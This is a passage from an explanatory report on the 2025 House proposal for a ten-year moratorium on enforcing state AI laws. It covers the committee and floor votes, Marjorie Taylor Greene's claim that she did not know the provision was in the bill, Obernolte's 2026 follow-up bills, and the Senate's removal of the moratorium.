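The attorneys general had an institutional interest in opposing the moratorium, since it would have limited their power to bring cases. They would also have had to work out which cases they could still bring, and Republicans among them were opposing their own party's bill.

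Some Republican senators shared their view, though they had no vote in the House. On May 21, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, said Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive." Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed the provision.

### The Budget Committee

The House Budget Committee combines the other committees' work into one bill and may not change its substance. On Friday, May 16, it rejected the bill by 21 votes to 16. Four Republicans voted no for fiscal reasons: Chip Roy of Texas, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma and Andrew Clyde of Georgia. They complained that the bill would increase deficits, that its Medicaid work requirements would not start until 2029, and that it kept clean energy tax credits for too long. A fifth, Lloyd Smucker of Pennsylvania,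 supported the bill but switched his vote to no so that he could ask the committee to vote again.

That vote came late on Sunday, May 18. After talks with party leaders, the four holdouts voted "present," which counts neither for nor against, and the committee approved the bill 17 to 16.

### The Rules Committee

The wording of the moratorium next changed in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate and decides which amendments members may offer. Republican leaders used a manager's amendment, a package of late changes to a bill, to win over the remaining holdouts. It moved the start of the Medicaid work requirements up to the end of 2026 and ended some clean energy credits sooner. The amendment also revised section 43201, which contained the moratorium.

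According to Hendrix and Lima-Strong, the Rules Committee added the exemption for laws that carry a criminal penalty. An Energy and Commerce spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed consultation with unnamed consumer protection groups. The stated aims were to keep laws against child sexual abuse material enforceable and to preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

That explains the criminal exemption, but not the rest of the revision. The new reference to interstate commerce has no obvious connection to child sexual abuse material. It matches Obernolte's constitutional argument and may have been meant to answer the objection that Congress was exceeding its powers, though the committee did not say so.

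Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium struck from the bill at this stage, but the Rules Committee defeated the effort. The rule for debate allowed no amendments from the floor and treated the manager's amendment as adopted once the House approved the rule, so members did not vote separately on the moratorium or its new wording.

### The vote of May 22

The House passed the bill early on Thursday, May 22, by 215 votes to 214. All 212 Democrats who voted were against it, as were two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, who both objected that it would add to deficits and debt. Andy Harris of Maryland, chairman of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, voted "present" and said the bill needed more work on deficits and on waste in Medicaid. Two other Republicans missed the vote.

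One more Republican vote against the bill would have produced a tie and defeated it, so any Republican who supported it could have threatened to vote no unless the moratorium came out. The holdouts instead used their votes to bargain over Medicaid, energy credits and state tax deductions. The vote is good evidence that House Republicans were willing to accept the moratorium as part of the package, but it is a poor measure of how many wanted it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted yes, later said she hadn't known about it.

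### Obernolte's second attempt

In February 2026, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, Obernolte called it "very misunderstood." He said he was "shocked" when it got out of committee and "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty. His shock at the committee vote is hard to believe, because Republicans had six more seats than Democrats on the committee and defeated every Democratic amendment that came to a vote.

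His account of the purpose is more consistent with what he said in 2025. He said that the federal government needed to "go first" and define which parts of AI regulation belonged to the states, and that the moratorium was never meant to be a long-term solution. But he now said that preemption and federal rules should come "at the same time in the same piece of legislation." The 2025 provision had separated them, which was its critics' main complaint.

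In June 2026, Obernolte put the new approach into a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. He worked with Trahan, who had supported Pallone's amendment, and Peters joined them in releasing it.

Section 121 of the draft would stop states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In one respect this goes further than the moratorium, which left states free to pass laws they could not enforce. In most others it is much narrower:

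- It covers the development of AI models, not their use, so states could still regulate how employers or landlords use AI.
- It exempts generally applicable laws and common-law remedies in plain terms, without the linked conditions that made the 2025 exceptions so hard to read.
- It expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

The draft would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. Like the preemption, these requirements would expire after three years unless Congress voted to extend them.

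Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would still preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The office described the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized." The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

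Carson called this preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum protections in current state law into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." Unlike in 2025, critics could now compare the state protections with a federal substitute and argue that the substitute was too weak.

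The sponsors introduced part of the draft on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Peters welcoming uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Republicans had made the same complaint about a patchwork at the 2025 markup. According to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill would preempt new state duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave states their authority to protect consumers and minors.

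Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pressed for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action since the bill's referral to committee. Committees had approved 11 other AI bills or related measures over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the moratorium had become law with the rest of the budget bill in July 2025, states would by then have been unable to enforce most of their AI laws for more than fourteen months, unless the moratorium had led Congress to act sooner.

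## Did House members know the moratorium was in the bill?

On June 3, 2025, twelve days after the House vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote on X that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She appears to be the only House Republican who has said so publicly. The moratorium had been in the published text for eleven days before the vote, so Greene could have known about it, but there are good reasons to believe she didn't.

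### Greene's statements

Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote in a post that she "did not know about this section on pages 278-279" and otherwise "would have voted NO" (Nitzberg, 2025, *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision*). She called the moratorium "a violation of state rights" and said that Congress should be reducing federal power, not state power. She argued that it was potentially dangerous to restrict the states because people have "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years." She asked the Senate to remove the provision and promised to vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

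A NewsNation host asked Greene the same day how she could have missed the moratorium. According to Mediaite's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Gets Cornered in Hearing*, she answered that members don't get the full text "until very close to the time to vote for it" and that this was "one section that was two pages that I didn't see."

On June 4, at a hearing of a House subcommittee that Greene chaired, Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, asked whether she regretted her vote. She replied that she was "proud to have voted for that bill to fund border security." Her answer is consistent with her post, in which she objected to one section and not to the whole bill, though Mediaite treated it as a reversal.

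Greene also gave a five-minute speech on the House floor that day, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints under the heading "Protecting Federalism." "You don't destroy federalism for one industry," she said. She said people had defended the moratorium to her as a way to help American companies compete with China. She thought the companies could compete without it, because governors and legislatures that wanted their business would make it easy for them to operate.

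In a phone call with Fox News that Wednesday, she explained her mistake differently, saying she should have "been able to trust Republicans, that we wouldn't be destroying federalism." This answer is more revealing than the one about late text because it suggests she hadn't thought she would need to check the bill for such a provision.

Greene returned to the subject on June 5 at a House Oversight Committee hearing on the federal government and AI. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she said, as MeriTalk reported. She called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and warned that people in Georgia would go hungry if AI took their jobs and the state could not pass laws to protect them. She repeated that she would vote no "because of this clause."

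Greene raised other worries in her posts that week, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). She feared that AI could raise unemployment in her manufacturing district from 2.8% to one of the highest rates in the country. She also feared that governments would force landowners to sell property for AI infrastructure, although the moratorium gave nobody the power to take land.

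House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to remove the provision for Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, quoted him saying that state rules had "national security implications" and that some of the analysis was classified. He thought a federal response would be appropriate. Greene answered that she had not seen a federal bill and would not give up federalism for the promise of one.

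Greene criticized the moratorium more harshly after the Senate parliamentarian approved a rewritten version. On June 23 she called it a "POISON PILL" and a "dirty trick," and said that "those who snuck it in" would be to blame if the bill failed, as Caldwell (2025) reported in *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*.

### Other House Republicans

Several news stories in June made it sound as if a group of Republicans had discovered the moratorium too late. MeriTalk wrote that several Republican lawmakers were threatening to vote no if the provision stayed, but it quoted only one House member, Greene, making that threat. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, mentioned criticism from "representatives who voted for the bill" and also quoted only Greene.

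Mike Flood of Nebraska, the other Republican who admitted that part of the bill had surprised him, told a town hall that he had been unaware of a section restricting judges' use of contempt findings against people who disobey their orders, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). He said of the moratorium, "I don't have any issues with it," in the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*, and compared AI to privacy, where even insurers regulated by the states were asking for a federal standard.

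Raw Story's *House GOP 'didn't know' what was in the spending bill*, which summarizes reporting by the news site NOTUS, names only Flood and Greene as members who had missed something. The New York Times also quoted Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, who wanted the Senate to improve the bill. Ogles wanted deeper spending cuts. Neither man said he had overlooked the moratorium.

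It is unclear whether members of the House Freedom Caucus knew about the moratorium when they voted. Nearly all of them voted for the bill in May. In June, according to Axios (2025), conservatives in the caucus wrote a letter saying they wanted the moratorium taken out. Axios did not report that they had been unaware of it when they voted. They may have known about it and accepted it for the sake of the rest of the bill, or they may have paid attention to it only after Greene's post.

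Their opposition was also weaker than the letter suggests. Late in June a reporter asked Andy Harris, the caucus chairman, whether the issue was high on the group's radar. "Not at all," he replied, adding that it was "not going to be a deal-breaker for anyone." Caldwell (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’?*, collected similar answers from other Republicans:

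- Eric Burlison of Missouri said he could see both sides and that it was not a deal-breaker for him.
- Michael Cloud of Texas was concentrating on spending levels.
- Mark Harris of North Carolina had just heard from the music industry about copyright, but said AI was "not a top-tier issue" for him.

Chip Roy of Texas was more critical and said states use AI regulations "to protect their constituents." None of them said he had been unaware of the moratorium in May.

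Greene is therefore the only member documented as having missed the moratorium, though probably not the only one who did. Other members had little reason to come forward after seeing how people treated her. Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, told her that reading the bill was her "one job," and the conservative commentator Dana Loesch also said she should have read it. Washington Examiner (2025) reported an even ruder reply from Mark Pocan, a Wisconsin Democrat. The New York Times reported that Greene was not sure whether colleagues had missed provisions too.

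A member could also know about the moratorium and misunderstand it. At the June 5 hearing Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, defended it by saying that Washington was requesting, not mandating, a pause in enforcement. The bill he had voted for provided that no state "may enforce" the laws it covered. Higgins was right that states could still pass AI laws, contrary to Greene's claim that the section took away their right to make them. Higgins's description of the pause as a request was closer to the version that Senate Republicans released that day, which used federal money to persuade states to stop regulating AI.

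### What members could have known

Any member who followed technology news in May would have heard of the moratorium. Privacy Daily (2025) was reporting senators' reactions by May 13, two days after the text came out. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) on May 16 said that House Republicans had "outraged state governments" by adding the clause. State attorneys general, securities regulators and about 140 organizations had objected in writing before the vote.

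Members could also have learned of the moratorium inside the Capitol. MeriTalk reported that the subcommittee hearing of May 21 centered on it. The same day, an opponent of the bill told the House that a ten-year block on state regulation of AI was "tucked into this bill," according to the Congressional Record. Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, later wrote that he had brought up the moratorium during the debate.

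Defending herself online, Greene wrote of the members who had voted against the bill that "NONE of them said a single word about this clause until I went public." That was wrong, because Democrats had forced a committee vote on removing the moratorium three weeks before her post.

Her complaint about late text is better founded. The final version of the bill reached the floor at 10:40 p.m. on May 21, according to The New York Times, about eight hours before the vote the next morning. The Congressional Record shows the House taking up the rule for debate at about 11:50 p.m. The bill was 1,037 pages long, so a member who started at 10:40 would have had to read more than two pages a minute without stopping to finish before the vote.

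The moratorium and its ten-year term had been in the text since May 11, and the late revision changed only the wording around them. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) also says the provision "wasn't a late inclusion." The rush on the last night could explain why a member did not know about the criminal exemption, but not why she did not know about the moratorium.

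Members of Congress also have staff who usually vet long bills for provisions that might cause trouble, as The Daily Beast's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Scrambles to Explain Voting for Trump’s Bill* pointed out. A ten-year limit on state power was an obvious provision to flag for a member who cares about states' rights, so either Greene's staff missed it or their warning did not reach her.

Still, the moratorium would have been easy to miss. The section was about 450 words long, and Greene did not sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Chairman Guthrie had done little to publicize it, even among fellow Republicans. In the days before the vote, the party was arguing about other parts of the bill.

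The New York Times called the size of the bill a "politically expedient excuse" that members of Congress often use to defend their votes. Greene had a motive to use it, since she wanted credit for the bill's border and tax provisions without responsibility for the moratorium. But she could have achieved both without claiming ignorance, by saying that she had accepted the moratorium to pass the bill and now wanted the Senate to remove it. Instead, she gave an explanation that made her look careless, and the reporting contains no sign that she had discussed the moratorium before June. She plausibly did not know about it, but her suggestion that members had no real chance to know is not credible.

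### If Greene had voted no

The bill passed 215 to 214, so it would have failed if Greene had voted no and no other vote had changed. It would also have failed if she had been absent or voted "present," because the vote would have been tied.

The one-vote margin does not show that the moratorium decided the outcome. A no vote from Greene would have defeated the bill only if nobody else had reacted, and the same is true of each of the other 214 Republicans who voted yes. Two Republicans missed the vote. If leaders had brought both to the floor and both had voted yes, the bill would have passed 216 to 215 even with Greene opposed.

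Leaders could also have removed the moratorium. They were already making late changes to win over holdouts, and had revised the moratorium section itself. Johnson had set his own deadline of Memorial Day for passing the bill, four days after the vote. A defeat on the floor might not have been final either, since the Budget Committee had rejected the bill on a Friday and approved it that Sunday.

Johnson's refusal in June to drop the moratorium is weak evidence that he would have held firm in May, because by then the House had passed the bill and he didn't need Greene's vote until the Senate sent it back. Events in July are better evidence, and they show that Republican leaders wanted the moratorium but wanted the tax and spending bill much more. Although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly supported the moratorium, the White House said after the Senate removed it that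 President Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's bill, according to Cheddar.

If Greene had known about the provision in May and threatened to vote no, the House would most likely have passed the bill a little later, with the moratorium removed or weakened. She might instead have backed down, as other holdouts did, because she strongly supported the rest of the bill.

### The Senate's removal of the moratorium

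After tying the moratorium to federal funding, Senate Republicans cut it from ten years to five, according to The Markup. A compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, as Inside Privacy reported. The Senate passed the rest of the bill the same day on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The House approved the bill without the moratorium on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, with Greene voting yes.
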